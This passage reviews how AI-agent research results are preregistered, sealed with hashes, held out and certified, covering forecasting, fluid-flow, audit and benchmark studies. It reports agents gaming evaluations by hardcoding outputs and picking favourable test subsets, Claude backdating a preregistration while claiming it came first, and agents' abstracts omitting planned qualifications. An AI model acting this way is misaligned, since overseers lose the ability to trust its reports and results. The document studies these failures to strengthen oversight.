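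Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops most of the forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Two settings control how many it drops and how strongly it equalises. Diebold and Shin reported results for the settings that turned out best, which nobody could have known when making the forecasts. Shin asked the agents for a rule that chooses the settings using only past data.

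The score was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. A method's relative error is its score divided by that of the simple average. With the hindsight settings, peLASSO had a relative error of 0.93, meaning its error was 7% smaller than the simple average's.

### Results of the three runs

Each run used Claude Opus 4.6, started from the simple average and had a budget of about 200 experiments. The agents made 661 attempts in total, and 149 improved on the best score so far. The evaluator scored each attempt on 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Shin then extended the data to the end of 2025, which added 36 quarters.

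The table also includes two rules that Diebold and Shin had designed. At each date, both rules pick the group of up to six forecasters whose average was most accurate in recent quarters. The figures in brackets are one-sided p-values for an advantage over the simple average.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 (0.177) | 0.861 (0.234) |
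| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 (0.127) | 0.739 (0.108) |
| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 (0.852) | 1.165 (0.755) |
| Human rule, fixed window | 0.954 | 0.974 (0.240) | 0.932 (0.347) |
| Human rule, flexible window | 0.916 | 0.974 (0.127) | 1.020 (0.602) |

Run 3 went from 19% better than the average to 9% worse on the holdout. Without the holdout, readers would have seen three successes, with run 3 in second place. The other two methods kept some of their advantage, but no p-value in the table is below 0.05.

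The gains from runs 1 and 2 shrank by more than half. Overfitting probably explains part of this, but the period also changed, and the human rule with a flexible window lost a similar share of its advantage.

The holdout overturned the claim that run 3 was an improvement, but it did not establish that run 3 is worse than the average. The one-sided p-value of 0.852 for run 3 being better corresponds to about 0.15 for it being worse, which is also inconclusive. Shin later rebuilt the whole dataset from current official figures, and run 3's relative error on the 36 quarters fell from 1.089 to 0.962. Without 2020, it was still poor, at 1.205. In a March version of the paper, Shin took the change as a sign that run 3 was sensitive to revisions in the growth figures. In the August version, Shin calls the difference not meaningful because the p-values are so large.

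The 36 quarters also contain less information than 36 independent observations would. Each forecast covers growth over a full year, so forecasts for neighbouring quarters overlap by nine months and tend to have similar errors. Shin's figures imply that the four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic began, account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so the main holdout result largely measures how each method performed in that year.

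### How the agents drifted from the task

In the contract, Shin told the agents to concentrate on tuning peLASSO and not to combine it with other methods, but also suggested that they combine earlier near-misses and try "more radical approaches" if they ran out of ideas.

The log of run 3 shows the task changing gradually. The second experiment used a standard tuning technique and cut the error from 1.504 to 1.469. By experiment 45 the agent had changed how the method penalised each forecaster, and the error was 1.384, below the 1.400 that peLASSO achieved with hindsight. At experiment 138 the agent was blending in a second method, which brought the error to 1.253, and the final error was 1.216. On the holdout, two earlier versions without the blend had relative errors of 1.005 and 1.020, compared with 1.089 for the final version. The late additions improved the search score but probably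 made the method worse.

Runs 1 and 2 moved further from the task. Run 1 weighted forecasters by their accuracy in the last two quarters, using the 14th power of the error, after the agent had tried powers from 2 to 20. Run 1 held up better than run 3, which had stayed closest to peLASSO, even though such a high exponent looks like overfitting, so departing from the instructions was a poor predictor of whether a method would fail.

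The evaluator could not have prevented the drift. It can control which data a script receives, but it scores any script that produces a forecast, whatever the method. Shin's remedy is to record the whole path so that readers can see where it departed from the task.

### A timing advantage that the holdout could not detect

Run 2's search error of 0.767 should have prompted suspicion, because the contract's realistic target was 1.42 to 1.48. In *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020), a method designed by people had an error of 1.450 on the same survey, compared with 1.502 for the simple average.

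Most of run 2's advantage came from its last step. The method takes the median of the forecasters who have recently been most accurate, then subtracts 80% of its own latest error. If the last forecast was one point too high, the method lowers the next one by 0.8 points. Without this correction, its relative error on the holdout was 0.990 instead of 0.811.

Shin's evaluator let a method use the latest forecast error before it would have been known. As Diebold and Shin explain, the survey in the first quarter of 2007 asked for growth between the third quarters of 2006 and 2007. To combine those forecasts, the evaluator gave a method the actual growth figures up to the second quarter of 2007. Statisticians would have published the last figure around August 2007, roughly half a year after the survey, and it covered nine of the twelve months that the forecasters were trying to predict.

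Run 2 therefore corrected old forecasts with newer information, while its benchmark, the simple average, used none of it. By August the forecasters could have updated their own forecasts too. The evaluator gave every method the same figures, but run 1 and the human rules used them only to choose or weight forecasters, a much weaker use. Shin treats the correction as a fix for persistent short-run bias and does not discuss the publication delay.

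This probably explains a large part of run 2's success. The holdout could not detect this advantage because Shin scored the later quarters under the same timing rule. As with the dataset shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study, testing on new items from the same source repeats the flaw in the evaluation.

### What full preregistration would have added

The August version has an explicit rule that the holdout is "scored once, by the researcher, after the search has ended". In the March version, Shin called the holdout "a genuine holdout", and the results for the three runs were the same. The August version is more cautious, describing holdout results as a guardrail rather than proof.

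Shin's one-time evaluation scored all three final methods on the same 36 quarters. If three worthless methods are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. Shin also scored six intermediate versions to see which components mattered. Counting both datasets and the results with and without 2020, the nine agent-made methods have 36 p-values. The smallest is 0.054, for an intermediate version of run 2. Had it been 0.04, readers could not have told whether it reflected a discovery or was the lowest of 36 p-values by chance. Shin reported every run, so readers can at least count the tests.

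The paper also sets no threshold for success, and the verdict depends on the threshold chosen. No method beats the average at the 5% significance level. Runs 1 and 2 pass if the threshold is scoring better than the human rules, and only run 2 passes if the error must be at least 10% below the average's.

After the search, Shin also had to decide how to fill in missing forecasts, which version of the growth data to use and which quarters to exclude as pandemic quarters. The exclusion covers 2020 but not the spring of 2021, when comparison with the lockdown a year earlier distorted annual growth. The p-values also depend on how the test allows for errors that persist from one quarter to the next. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) provides the software for the test, including a plot of how sensitive the result is to that choice. Nothing suggests that Shin made these choices to favour a result,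 and reporting the figures with and without 2020 helps, but a dated plan would have settled them in advance.

### What the language model may already know

The workspace did not contain the holdout data, but official growth figures are public, and Shin notes that an agent with internet access could download them. The recommended safeguards include turning off that access, but Shin does not say whether it was off for these runs.

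Claude Opus 4.6's training data also almost certainly covered most of the holdout years, and Shin acknowledges that this leaves some risk of look-ahead. The agents wrote fixed rules and did not make the forecasts, so this training could help only indirectly. For instance, a model trained on accounts of the collapse and rebound of 2020 and 2021 might be more likely to write rules that react quickly to recent errors.

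The effect was probably small here, because the final rules, as Shin describes them, contain no dates or special treatment of particular years, and the agents chose which changes to keep by their scores on data from before 2017. But the log isn't enough to confirm this, because its one-line descriptions record what the agent tried and not where the idea came from. The risk would be much greater in a study where the language model produced the forecasts. An agent trained only on text from before 2017 would avoid the risk, but no such model could do this work.

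### Scoring a frozen rule on future quarters

A stronger design would freeze the rule now and score it on future quarters. As in a drug trial, the data would not exist yet, so nobody would need to keep them hidden, and a public, dated hash of the script would be enough to show that the rule was fixed in advance.

If the rule also had to deliver each forecast soon after the survey, the timing problem in run 2 would be obvious immediately, because the latest error the rule needs would not exist yet. The plan would have to specify what the rule does instead. It would also need a new way to handle missing answers, because Shin filled some gaps by interpolating between a forecaster's earlier and later answers, which is impossible in real time.

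The drawback is a long wait. According to the ECB, the target quarter ends nine months after the survey round begins. If a rule were frozen before the January 2027 survey, its first target quarter would end in September 2027. Diebold and Shin report that the first official estimate comes about 30 days after a quarter ends and that routine revisions take up to 100 days. They waited about a year for nearly final figures. Each later quarter would add only one score, so a holdout as long as Shin's would not be complete until the summer of 2036.

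Even that might not be long enough. If run 2's advantage were real and future quarters resembled the 32 holdout quarters outside 2020, the method would need about 57 new quarters, or 14 years, for an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. This is a rough calculation from run 2's p-value. On the same assumptions, run 1 would need about 40 years.

Planned interim analyses, as in a drug trial, could end the test earlier if the advantage were large. Researchers could also register the same rule for the survey's inflation and unemployment forecasts, which would give three scores per quarter. These scores would not be independent, because a shock like the pandemic disrupts all the forecasts together. A rule developed for growth also may not suit inflation.

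## Preregistrations enforced by code and file hashes

Shin's forecasting study had a holdout but no dated plan, and only the researcher's discipline limited the holdout to one use. In several other 2026 studies, researchers working with AI agents used software that opened the test data or ran the experiment only after the plan was recorded. They also froze their files by recording hashes, or digital fingerprints. The most complete example is Modgil's November 2026 study of neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow.

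### How a hash fixes a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The most common one, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing even one letter produces a completely different one. The function is designed to make it infeasible to create another file with the same code.

For *ContextEcho* (2026), the researchers published hashes for 15 preregistration files, then replaced the author line with a placeholder in the copies for anonymous review. This accidentally made the six files that had an author line fail the hash check. The other nine passed.

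Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, identifies each saved state of a project, or commit, by a hash that depends on every file in it and on the previous commit. Nobody can therefore alter an old file without changing the identifiers of all later commits. Readers of *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) can verify its preregistrations by retrieving the commits it lists and recomputing the hashes.

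### The seal on the fluid-flow data

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted Modgil's preregistrations, wrote and ran the simulator, the training and the evaluation, and kept the log. Modgil gave the agent a written brief for each part of the project and signed off on the hypotheses, controls, decision rules and budgets, as well as each opening of the test data.

Three studies each had their own preregistration and test data, which a frozen script opened once. In the first study, single use depended on everyone following the protocol. In the second and third, the loading program opened a test set only if the frozen evaluation script had set a flag and the preregistration it named was committed and unmodified. The hashes of all the trained networks were also committed beforehand, so nobody could swap in a better network after seeing the data.

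This seal protects against accidents, such as an agent loading every data file it finds, but it would not stop someone determined to see the data. The agent that wrote the evaluation code could presumably have written a way around it. The data also came from a simulator, so anyone with the program and its settings can regenerate the same flows without using the loader.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes a similar lock on the analysis. The code would collect data or compute results only if it ran, unmodified, from the commit that the protocol had fixed for that round.

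Such a lock has no effect unless someone activates it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) reports on a three-month project in which an agent tested ways to compress language models. The project had a program that was supposed to block publication of any experiment that hadn't been preregistered. When Lu checked in September 2026, none of the project's settings files activated the program, and there was no evidence that they ever had. The commit dates still place the plans before the pilot experiments, but Lu points out that a timestamp only records the order and doesn't enforce it.

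### Three registered verdicts

Each of Modgil's networks compresses a snapshot of the flow into a list of numbers, called a latent. The studies tested whether latents are organised around physical quantities and whether changing a latent can control such a quantity. One example is enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid is rotating. Modgil fixed the wording of the verdicts in advance, and the scripts applied it.

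| Study | Hypothesis | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network trained to predict the flow organises its latent around fluid quantities | Failed all three criteria | Not supported |
| 2 | Training a network to redraw the flow makes enstrophy prominent in its latent, and a common regularizer reduces this | First part held; second part held for one of two network types | Partially supported |
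| 3 | A new design provides working controls for the strength and the spectral shape of the flow | Both controls worked in 3 of 5 new training runs, against a bar of 4 | Partially supported |

The main criterion in Study 1 required at least three of five quantities to be much easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one. One of the three had to be the share of the area dominated by rotation, which a network can't compute from the flow's strength alone. Three quantities passed, but that one didn't, so the verdict was "not supported". Without the clause requiring it, the verdict would have been "partially supported".

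A researcher free to set the rule afterwards could have dropped the clause as too strict. Modgil found that without the clause, a network trained on made-up, non-physical dynamics would also have met the criterion, as would one trained only on still frames.

Study 3 was too small to measure how reliable the design is. It succeeded in 3 of 5 training runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the success rate. With a threshold of 4 successes in 5 runs, a design that works 80% of the time would fail about a quarter of the time, and one that works half the time would pass about a fifth of the time. One of the two failures was narrow, with a score of −0.09 against a tolerance of −0.05 on one of the two test sets. Modgil recommends at least ten new runs, though even 8 successes in 10 would leave an interval of 44% to 97%.

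The registration prevented a much more flattering summary. A second rule for finding the shape control, listed as secondary in the plan, also gave both controls in 3 of 5 runs, but not the same three. If success under either rule counted, the shape control worked in all five runs and in none of the six comparison networks. Modgil reports this combined count as post hoc and gives it no weight in the verdict, because it allows each run two attempts. The coding agent had put the chance of a full pass at 60% in the preregistration, and it would have been right under the combined count.

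### New data with old networks

Study 2 had a source of luck that sealed data can't remove. In its second hypothesis, Modgil predicted that a regularizer would lower enstrophy's prominence, measured as a correlation between 0 and 1, by at least 0.20 in both types of network. The regularizer is an extra term in training that discourages the numbers in the latent from duplicating one another.

For networks that redraw the local rotation of the fluid, the hypothesis failed because newly trained networks gave a drop of only 0.149. The networks from the exploratory stage gave a drop of 0.262 on the same sealed data and would have passed. The two groups differed only in their random seeds. Modgil had formed the hypothesis by studying the earlier networks, and the chance features that favored it were in those networks' weights, so they carried over to data the networks had never seen.

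The earlier plan was to score the existing networks without retraining, but Modgil changed it before unsealing the data. Under the earlier plan, the hypothesis would have passed a clean, single-use test.

A team that claims a training recipe works therefore needs to test it with new training runs as well as new data. If the team only wants to release one trained model, it can test that model, because any gain from a lucky training run will also be present in the released model.

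The failure is also not decisive. Modgil's 95% interval for the drop, 0.105 to 0.193, excludes 0.20, but it reflects only the variation between simulated flows. The spread among the six new networks (three with the regularizer and three without) suggests a standard error of about 0.05, so a true drop of 0.20 would be about one standard error from the result.

### What single use ruled out afterwards

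Modgil did not reload the sealed sets after they had been used, even to make a figure. The figure illustrating the Study 3 controls uses a frame from the exploration data instead.

Another refusal had higher stakes. Before measuring each output, the evaluation script subtracted the field's average value, because changing the latent sometimes added an average that this kind of flow can't have. In one of the three successful runs, the subtraction removed a sizeable offset from 23% of the frames at one extreme of the shape control. If that run passed only because of the subtraction, then without it only two of the five runs would have succeeded, which the registered rule classed as a failure.

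Modgil declined to re-evaluate the run on the sealed data without the step. On the exploration data, leaving out the step did not change whether the run passed. This is reassuring, but the offset was less common in the exploration data, occurring in about 16% of frames.

The refusal was stricter than necessary. The networks were frozen and the verdict had already been reached, so a repeat evaluation labelled as post hoc could not have changed either. But a ban without exceptions is easy to follow. Allowing exceptions would have required someone to judge each request, and Modgil would have both made the requests and judged them.

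It would have been better to anticipate the question and have the frozen script score every run with and without the subtraction and save a few frames for plotting during the one permitted opening. Modgil could also have generated another test set, since a simulator can produce as much new data as needed.

The programme took about two weeks and used about 70 logged hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. Study 3, including its training runs, took about nine of those hours. The total excludes some 70 small pilots run before the first preregistration, which are summarised in the log but can't be reproduced from the public repository.

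Modgil also lists the departures from the protocol, some of which look more serious than they were. The preregistrations for Studies 2 and 3 are still marked "DRAFT" because removing the word later would have altered a committed file. The logs mark the repository as modified during the test runs, partly because unsealing the data added a line to a log. Readers can check both explanations against the commits. An amendment to the first preregistration came seven minutes after the original and before any evaluation.

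### An amendment after three results

Hashes can show that a system stayed the same even when the plan for judging it changed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) tested whether a coding agent could choose a research question, carry out the study and write the paper without help. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file. The preregistration called for five further runs, excluded the pilot and required every run to be reported.

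Fujimura amended the plan after three of the five runs had finished and their results were known. The amendment counted the pilot as the first run and dropped the last one. Fujimura's stated reason was that the pilot had used identical instructions, models and settings, and a comparison with the frozen files confirmed this. Fujimura reports the amendment as a deviation.

The comparison shows that the pilot was technically eligible, but not that the choice to include it was independent of its result. Including the pilot did not improve the papers' ratings, since both external AI reviewers scored its paper below the average of the other four. But it made the headline claim, that all five runs produced a finished paper, more likely to hold. At the time of the amendment, two registered runs could still have failed, and the amendment replaced one of them with a run that had already succeeded.

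A second choice also came after results were in. Fujimura decided to use reviews of the PDFs as the main result after one AI reviewer had already rated the papers as plain-text files. The average was 5.4 out of 10 either way, so the choice made no difference.

The agents also departed from their own plans. In one run, the agent wrote down before the experiment which outcomes would require it to qualify its main result. Its planned control tests on scrambled data then produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the abstract of its first draft left out the qualification. In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. This closely resembles the outcome switching that Goldacre and colleagues found in medical journals.

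In both cases, another AI model with access to the plans and records reran the analysis and told the agent what was wrong. The first agent then rewrote its conclusion to say that the effect was not established. A frozen plan made the discrepancy visible, but somebody still had to compare the plan with the paper.

### Late registrations and a wrong program

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many faults an AI model finds when it checks code, results and data produced by another company's model. Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. Each study that called a model had to be preregistered before its first call, and any amendment had to be numbered and dated.

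Dong names two analyses that had no valid registration. One regraded old audit findings under different rules for what counts as a flag. A stronger model from the same company as the code's author flagged 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the standard auditor under the registered rule, but 25 points more under the loosest rule. Regrading required no new model calls, so an agent could easily have tried many rules, and readers need to know which rule came first.

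The other analysis was registered, but Claude wrote the registration a day after computing and committing the result, and stated in it that the registration came first. Dong has withdrawn that document. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this practice "PARKing" (preregistering after the results are known) and argues that journals cannot detect it. In this case, the project's commit history contradicted the document. The case is less serious because an earlier amendment had already set the method, but several of the comparisons were new.

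Two amendments in the science studies were also late. One was recorded at the same time as the rebuilt test items it was supposed to govern, and the other after two of the pilot readings it covered. Dong lists both as errata. Human researchers have similar lapses. According to *Big little lies*, a survey of ways to manipulate statistical results, preregistered plans are often vague, researchers change their analyses without saying so, and some write the plan after the fact.

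The most worrying error occurred in one study where the auditor read the wrong program 384 times, because the code looked programs up by problem and one problem could have more than one program. The automatic checks all passed. They compared the program across the experimental conditions, and every condition used the same wrong one. Claude noticed the error only when it read through a rating sheet and saw a program return the correct answer where it was supposed to return a wrong one.

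A registered test can pass because of this kind of bug. Lu's plan, which nobody had altered, included a prediction that two properties of a language model would have a correlation of at least 0.40. The measured correlation was 0.523, so the test passed. Lu later discovered that, on average, 84% of the text positions behind one of the measurements were padding. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.047.

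For now, readers have to take Dong's account largely on trust, because the repository with the preregistrations, amendments and reviews is not yet public.

### What the hashes prove

A reader who has a commit's identifier from the time of registration can prove that the plan, the code and the recorded network hashes have not changed since. The identifier doesn't prove the date of registration, because Git takes the date from the computer's clock, which the owner can change. A researcher who has not yet shared a repository can also rebuild its whole history with false dates.

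*Layered Mutability* (2026) shows why a preregistration's date matters. The script that computed its verdict did not match the registered rule, and the correction came 42 seconds after the verdict. The registered rule was two days older than the result, so the correction does not appear to have been made to suit the result. However, the repository was private, so only the researchers can vouch for its dates. An outside timestamp lets others check the date, and *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) had several for its preregistration.

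A hash also can't prove that nobody looked at the test data, because reading a file doesn't change it. Only an independent party holding the data could provide that assurance. Modgil's results are some indirect evidence that nobody looked, since a researcher who had seen the test data would be unlikely to register a threshold of 4 and then score 3.

A researcher could also register many similar experiments and discard the failures, which Yamada calls "overissuing". A hash cannot rule this out, and outside timestamps would not help, because the discarded plans could have had them too.

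Lu addresses overissuing with a catalogue from which nobody may delete an entry. It lists 18 finished studies, 17 of them with negative results. Someone hiding failures would probably not have published that many, so the catalogue is fairly convincing evidence against overissuing. But it depends on Lu and the agent entering every study, and the hashes can't reveal a study they left out.

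## The Discovery Certification Protocol and an outside test authority

The Discovery Certification Protocol relies on an outside authority to establish that nobody looked at the test data and that the team reported every attempt, neither of which a file hash can show. Ning, Zhong and colleagues proposed it in September 2026 in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. It is the fullest written design for certifying a result found by an AI agent, but so far they have tried it only on small tasks and without the authority.

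### From registration to the sealed score

The team registers its claim before the search begins. The registration fixes the baseline, the minimum gain, the model, the starting information, the agent's tools and budget, and how the audit will treat timeouts and invalid outputs.

The agent then searches and commits to one final output before anyone computes its score on the private test. If the team plans to run the agent ten times and keep the best result, all ten runs count as one registered attempt and share one budget.

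Gate 1 tests whether the output is useful. To pass, the lower confidence bound on the gain must reach the registered minimum. When the private items are a sample, the protocol uses an empirical Bernstein interval, which is valid for any scores between 0 and 1 but is wider than the usual interval.

The extra width makes small tests much harder to pass. In the earlier example, a method and a baseline agree on 85% of 1,000 items. At the 0.5% error level that the published audits assigned to this gate, a standard version of this wider interval has a lower bound about 7 points below the measured gain. If the minimum gain is 2 points, the method would have to beat the baseline by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 under the usual interval. With 10,000 items, the required gain would be about 3.6 points.

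### An error budget for repeated audits

A team whose method fails can improve it and ask for another audit, but every audit started uses part of the team's fixed error budget.

Suppose a team accepts a 5% chance of ever certifying a worthless method and plans up to five audits, each on fresh data. It can allow each audit a 1% chance of this error. The first method fails, a server crash stops the second audit, and the third method passes. The team has used 3% and has 2% left for two more audits. The crashed audit has to count, because otherwise a team could stop an audit that was going badly and claim that the server had crashed.

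If all five methods were worthless, the chance that at least one passed would be at most 5%, compared with 23% for five separate tests at 5% each. The team could also halve the share each time, which allows any number of audits but makes each one harder to pass than the last. The last two columns give the number of test items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the same real gain, relative to a single audit at 5%.

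| Audit | Equal share | Halving share | Items needed, equal | Items needed, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5% | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 1% | 0.63% | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| 4 | 1% | 0.31% | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| 5 | 1% | 0.16% | 1.6× | 2.3× |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Each frozen change gets fresh audit data, and later changes get a smaller share of the allowed error. Lonkar accepts that later changes will therefore need larger samples or end without a verdict. The scheme also compares important abilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one, so a series of small losses can't build up unnoticed. Lonkar supports the scheme with theory and a simulation, but has not tried it on a real agent.

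Better evidence comes from finance. In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a lifetime budget for testing trading rules. Each rule uses part of the budget when the agent registers it, and only later returns count as evidence. Abandoning a rule doesn't restore its share of the budget, and editing a rule uses a new share. In 3,000 simulated research programmes where every rule was worthless, the agent chose which rules to register by looking at their past scores. At least one rule passed in 1.77% of the programmes, compared with 18.4% when each rule was tested separately at the 5% level.

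The budget made real advantages slow to detect. In another simulation, Benhamou and colleagues divided the budget equally among 24 rules and gave one rule an artificial advantage of about 14% a year before costs. The test detected the advantage 70% of the time, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a programming language for research agents that enforces the accounting by making it impossible to test a hypothesis without updating the budget. The language controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. This suits a laboratory looking for leads, which can tolerate a few false ones, better than it suits a body issuing certificates.

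A team could still close a programme that has used up its budget and open a new one. Each published audit under the Discovery Certification Protocol that had all three gates was given a full 5% budget, divided among seven checks. Because the budget was set per audit, there is no 5% guarantee for the collection as a whole. An authority could set one budget per organisation or line of research, but it would have to decide when two projects are different enough to have separate budgets.

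### Could a fresh agent have done it without the experiments?

An output can pass Gate 1 even if the agent's experiments contributed nothing, because the language model might have been able to produce a good answer without them. In Gate 2, fresh agents with the same model and a matching budget try to reach the same score. They get the original starting information and any web pages the first agent read, but not its log or measurements. The claim fails if any of them reaches that score.

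If each fresh attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The published three-gate audits ran 96 attempts at an error level of 0.01. Setting (1 − *p*)^96 equal to 0.01 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.047

If none of the 96 attempts succeeds, we can conclude with 99% confidence that a fresh agent's chance of success is below about 4.7%.

Running more attempts tightens the bound but makes the gate harder to pass. If fresh agents succeed 1% of the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 96 attempts will succeed. The bound applies only to the registered model and budget, so a stronger model might find the answer easily.

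The gate did reject one claim. On a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items under several limits, an agent without the run's feedback found two solutions better than the one under audit. In another audit, the agent had to fill in a table with the performance of 16 versions of a program that predicts the drag on a yacht. The agent received two of the values, measured eight and predicted six. It scored 0.77, and the best of the 96 fresh agents scored 0.46. But the fresh agents couldn't take measurements, and the eight measured values were part of the output, so they had little chance of matching its score.

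Gate 2 makes an audit far more expensive than the run it checks. In five published three-gate audits, the total model cost was 100 to 240 times that of the original run. This was affordable because each run cost less than 50 cents. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study spent $18,000. At that price, 96 matching attempts could cost up to $1.7 million, minus whatever the fresh agents saved by not running experiments. A team that only claims its training recipe beats the baseline could reasonably settle for Gate 1.

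The optional Gate 3 restarts agents from the same point in the run with either real or uninformative feedback, to test whether the feedback itself helped.

### An authority that has not yet taken part

In the full design, an independent authority approves the question before the run, holds the sealed test, and anchors the records so that nobody can backdate or replace them. It countersigns the verdict at the end. Unlike existing test holders such as MIDRC, the authority would also know about every audit that started.

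Ning and colleagues ran the published audits themselves and issued no formal certificate. Readers can check part of the work with *DCP Audit*, a free program that recalculates the verdict from the saved records. It does not rerun the agents, so it can detect a wrong calculation or an altered file but cannot verify that the records are complete or that the test stayed sealed.

The audits also show the kind of decision an authority would face. In an audit on classifying beans, one fresh agent left an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the audit incomplete under its original rules. After seeing the Gate 2 scores, the researchers adopted a rule that such files don't matter, which changed the result to a pass. They label this pass exploratory and report the original verdict beside it. In an audit on speeding up a database, they corrected the checking program after it marked two test runs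 as incomplete, which changed the Gate 3 verdict from inconclusive to a pass.

Both changes look reasonable, and the researchers disclosed them. But they knew the results when they made the bean decision, and they benefited from it. An outside authority could have ruled on the extra file without seeing the scores. Nobody has tried this, so it is unknown whether an authority would rule quickly and consistently.

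### Separate agents for searching, scoring and auditing

AGENT4SCI, the set of scientific modelling tasks in *Automating ML for Science*, divides the work among several agents. In a pilot, agents worked on 12 tasks with the original research code and data. They gamed the evaluation in five tasks, for instance by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set or hardcoding the outputs.

The final design keeps the test data out of the searching agent's container. A second agent scores the submitted model in another container, which shares no files with the first, and a third agent, the auditor, reads the logs and code for signs of cheating. The benchmarks are public, so an agent with internet access might have been able to download the test data. The instructions forbade this, and the auditor checked for it.

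The auditor flagged none of the main runs. To test the auditing, the researchers used models from three companies. All three caught the five known cases of cheating from the pilot and classified 40 of the main runs as clean. This is good evidence that they can detect blatant cheating, but five cases are too few to show that they would catch subtler kinds.

AGENT4SCI separates the agents' roles, but one research team controlled all of them and saw every score. Each run had one final evaluation, but the team used the same test sets for four agents. It then tested two of those agents on them again, with extra instructions it had written after studying failures on the same tasks. The extra instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%, but by then the test sets could no longer provide a single-use final evaluation.

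The claim that agents beat the published best result on all 20 benchmarks also depends on taking the best of four test scores for each one. No single agent beat it on all 20, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 19.

The study differs most clearly from the Discovery Certification Protocol in how it treats failed runs. When an agent saved no usable model, the researchers repeated the whole search without a penalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 32 runs to produce 20 scores, including five runs for one benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the repeats probably inflate its result. Low scores did not trigger repeats, so the repeats mainly hide how often Gemini fails. The protocol would keep all 32 runs in the record.

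### Freezing changes before a held-out test

Ning is also the first author of two earlier studies that freeze an agent's choices and then score them once. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve programs that predict material properties. Each of seven searches could change only one part of the program, such as its input features or its model. After 701 attempts, the researchers froze the winner of each search with SHA-256 hashes and chose one option for each of ten properties. They then scored all the frozen winners on the holdout.

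For nine of the ten properties, the chosen option was also the best on the holdout, compared with about 2.3 expected by chance. However, a new way of representing the chemical elements improved predictions for crystals by an average of 1.4% during the search but made them 3.0% worse on the holdout.

The holdout was a published part of a public benchmark, and Ning and colleagues' own program held the answers. After the first results showed that two frozen changes worked well on different properties, they combined the changes and scored the combination on the same holdout. The average improvement on the six crystal properties rose from 19.0% to 26.3%. They tried only one combination and did no further tuning, so luck probably explains little of the increase, but the result is exploratory because this was adaptive reuse.

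The other study, *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), found larger losses. The biggest gain from changing the model fell from 4.1% on the validation data to 0.3% on the test data. In another set of tasks, adding outside training data gave a 2.2% gain on validation and a 1.9% loss on the test. The researchers link the first drop to luck in selection and the second to outside data that differed from the test data. They call their approach "certify-after-search" and contrast it with "constrain-during-search", which limits what an agent can learn from the held-out data while it is still searching.

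## Designs that reuse a test set with limited feedback

The main alternative to single use is to limit what an agent can learn from each test. A test set becomes less reliable as its results influence later candidates. If each result reveals very little, the set should stay useful for many more tests, and retiring it after one wastes data. Computer scientists have had proofs of this since 2015, and years of experience with well-known benchmarks suggest that even unrestricted reuse does less harm than the theoretical worst case. Two designs from 2026 apply limited feedback to AI agents.

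### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a counting argument to show why short answers are safe. Suppose an agent can ask 20 yes-or-no questions about a test set and learns nothing else about it. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of answers, and each leads the agent to one final method. The agent can therefore end up with at most 2^20 different methods, and a statistician can allow for all of them in advance.

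This costs less than it might seem. For scores between 0 and 1 on *n* items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error that holds for *M* methods at once:

margin = √(ln(2*M*/0.05) / (2*n*))

With 5,000 items, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one method and 4.2 points for a million methods. If the agent saw the exact score each time, each reply could take any of 5,001 values, and the margin after 20 replies would be about 13 points.

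Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a reusable holdout. The analyst explores the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each finding, the program compares the averages on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it only confirms this. If they differ, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the holdout average with random noise added, so that the reply depends very little on any single item. Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in the holdout size *n*, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

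Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer many more than *n*² queries from an adversary who adapts each query to the earlier answers. Later designs avoid this limit by solving an easier problem, estimating only how good the best method so far is.

### The Ladder leaderboard

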